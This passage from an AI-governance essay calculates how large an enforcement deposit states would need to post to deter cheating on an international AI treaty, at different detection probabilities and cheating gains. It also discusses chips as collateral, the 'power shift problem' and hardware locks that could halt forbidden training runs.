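| Detection probability (p) | Minimum deposit | Yearly cost of capital | Expected yearly loss from wrongful forfeiture | Total yearly cost |
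|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $11 billion | $0.33 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 0.30 | $33 billion | $1 billion | $0.17 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 0.10 | $100 billion | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 0.05 | $200 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion |
| 0.01 | $1,000 billion | $30 billion | $5 billion | $35 billion |

A state joins only if the treaty is worth more to it than the total in the last column. If V is the yearly value of the other members' compliance, the condition is

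V > 0.035 × G/p.

For a state that values the treaty at $5 billion a year, p therefore has to be above 7 percent. Below that, a deposit large enough to deter cheating costs an honest member more than the treaty is worth to it.

Mistakes also increase the required deposit. Under the earlier condition (p − q)D ≥ G, with q = 0.005, the minimum deposit barely changes at p = 0.3. At p = 0.05, it rises from $200 billion to $222 billion, and the yearly cost rises to $7.8 billion.

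Deposits this large would be hard to hold on a blockchain. At the early October 2026 price, $33 billion would buy about 12 million ETH, a tenth of all the ETH in existence. $200 billion would buy about 60 percent at the same price, but a purchase that large would move the price a great deal.

Chips would be much cheaper to post. A state that would have bought the chips anyway, and can use them almost as well remotely, pays little extra for capital. With $33 billion of chips abroad, its main costs would be the $170 million a year it can expect to lose through mistakes and whatever it spends on guarding and connecting the site.

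However, a state willing to post a full deposit may not need one. Suppose the treaty is worth $7 billion a year to a state, just enough to justify a deposit of $200 billion at p = 0.05. At 3 percent interest, $7 billion a year forever is worth about $233 billion today. If proof of cheating would end the treaty, a cheater has a 5 percent chance of losing that amount. The expected loss of $11.7 billion exceeds the $10 billion gain even without a deposit.

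The deposit therefore matters mainly when the violator would keep the treaty's benefits, or when its leaders care less about the distant future than the interest rate implies. Both seem likely. The other members may keep the treaty because it still restrains everyone else, and even an expelled state would benefit from their restraint. A president with two years left in office may give little weight to benefits 20 years away.

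### Gains too large for any deposit

The gain from cheating could be far larger than the estimated $10 billion. Powerful AI might change a country's position so much that today's penalties no longer influence it, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem". If no state will ever post a deposit of more than $1 trillion, the smallest detection probability that deters cheating is the gain, G, divided by $1 trillion.

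| Gain from cheating (G) | Detection probability needed with a $1 trillion deposit |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 10% |
| $500 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | 100% |
| More than $1 trillion | Not possible |

As G grows without limit, so does the required deposit G/p, even with perfect inspections. The treaty would presumably also become more valuable to its members, because each would have more to fear from a cheating rival. They would then be more willing to post a large deposit, but no state can post more than it owns. A state that expects to dominate the world has an enormous G and may also be able to recover its deposit.

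The deposit can be smaller if detection cancels the gain. The condition is then D ≥ G(1 − p)/p, so the required deposit approaches zero as p approaches 1, however large the gain. With $10 trillion at stake, a deposit of about $101 billion is enough if the chance of detection in time is 99 percent, and about $10 billion is enough at 99.9 percent. At 30 percent, the deposit would still have to be about $23 trillion.

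When the gain could be that large, a treaty has to stop the violation before it succeeds. Training a large AI system usually takes weeks or months, so inspectors who found a forbidden run early enough could have the chips switched off, if the chips had the locks described above. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on this kind of prevention. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and help the others confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. If it engages in dangerous AI activities anyway, the others may take "Protective Actions" against it.

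Deposits would work better for the smaller offences that prepare for a large one. Suppose a chip manufacturer could earn $40 million by getting 1,000 tampered devices past the testers. Aarne and Petrie's sampling scheme would have a 63 percent chance of detecting this, so a deposit of about $63 million would make it unprofitable. A large chip manufacturer could easily afford that.
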